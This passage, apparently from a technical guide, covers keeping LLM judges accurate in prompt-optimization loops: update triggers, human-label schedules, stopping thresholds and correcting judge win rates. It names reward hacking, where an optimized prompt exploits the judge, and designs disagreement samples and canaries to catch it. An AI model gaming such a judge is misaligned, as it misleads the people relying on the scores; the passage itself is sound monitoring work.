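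Updating the prompt reduced the judge's error over most runs, but it could also fit the prompt too closely to the earlier conversations. In one setting with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the updated prompt's error was 78% higher than the unchanged prompt's just after the shift, 106% higher after the next scheduled update, and 36% lower by the end.

The researchers also tried updating the prompt whenever the average error over recent ratings reached a threshold. The table gives the median error over the whole run for two ways of rewriting the prompt.

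| When to update | GEPA | Rewriting only the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 0.4 over 20 ratings | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Error of 0.6 over 20 ratings | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Error of 0.4 over 50 ratings | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Error of 0.6 over 50 ratings | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The most sensitive trigger did best, but it also updated most often, so the benefit may come from the extra updates. The experiment supplied a human rating for every turn immediately, whereas a team that labels 5% of its outputs would need 400 outputs to collect 20 ratings. No optimizer was run against the judge, so the study measured recovery from changing inputs, not from reward hacking.

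### A schedule for human labels

Human labels can measure the judge's accuracy or show how to improve it. Hard cases are more efficient for improvement, but a sample that overrepresents them can't be used to estimate accuracy, which needs random pairs. *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization* (Zhen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) chose varied items on which the judge's scores were unstable. With 16% of the training items labelled, the judge reached an accuracy that other selection methods needed 32% to 50% to match.

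Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 random human labels per condition, kept apart from any data used to tune the judge. The squared correlation between judge and human ratings should be at least 0.4, and below about 0.2 the judge adds almost nothing to the human labels. For a pairwise judge with accuracy $a$, the squared correlation is $(2a-1)^2$ if the judge's errors are balanced and each instruction wins about half the time. Under those conditions, 0.4 and 0.2 correspond to accuracies of about 82% and 72%.

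High agreement doesn't remove the need for labels. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when standard agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90. This is likely because even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random error.

The following schedule uses about 350 labels over 20 rounds. The stopping thresholds are suggestions based on simple probability calculations, and no study has tested the whole schedule.

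| When | Pairs to label | Result that stops the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 100 random pairs | The judge agrees with people on fewer than 82 |
| After rounds 5, 10 and 15 | 30 random pairs, plus 20 on which two judges disagree | People prefer the current prompt on 10 or fewer of the 30, or the judge agrees with them on 21 or fewer |
| Before deployment | 100 new random pairs | People prefer the final prompt on fewer than 59 |

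Each pair that people label during and after the run has one output from the original prompt and one from the latest. They label the pairs blind, as in the judge test described earlier. The 20 disagreements should be cases where the loop's judge prefers the latest prompt's output and a judge from another model family prefers the original's, since reward hacking is most likely there.

The loop stops if people prefer the latest prompt on 10 or fewer of 30 pairs, which will happen about 5% of the time if the two prompts are equally good. If the latest prompt's true win rate is 40%, this check will stop the loop only 29% of the time, so passing it is weak evidence that the prompt hasn't become worse. The agreement check is more sensitive. A judge that is still right 85% of the time will fail it about 3% of the time, and one whose accuracy has dropped to 65% will fail it about 77% of the time.

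After a failed check, the loop should pause while people label 70 more random pairs. If they don't prefer the latest prompt in more than half of all 100 pairs, the team should restore the last prompt that passed. If the judge's accuracy has fallen, the team can use the 20 disagreements to revise the judge's criteria, test the judge on fresh labels and restart the loop with new scores. A pass on a canary, a missing verdict or an unexpected change in output format should stop the loop immediately.

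The final labels can also correct the judge's estimate on a larger sample. Suppose the judge gives the final prompt a win rate of 62% on 1,000 pairs. On the 100 that people also labelled, the judge prefers it 64 times and people prefer it 55 times. Subtracting the nine-point difference gives an estimate of 53%. Arawjo describes a refined version of this correction that gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict people's choices poorly. With a squared correlation of 0.4, it makes the 100 labels about as informative as

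$$\frac{100}{1 - 0.4\,(1 - 100/1000)} \approx 156$$

labels without a judge. The standard error is then about four points, so a win rate of 53% is no reason to replace the original prompt.
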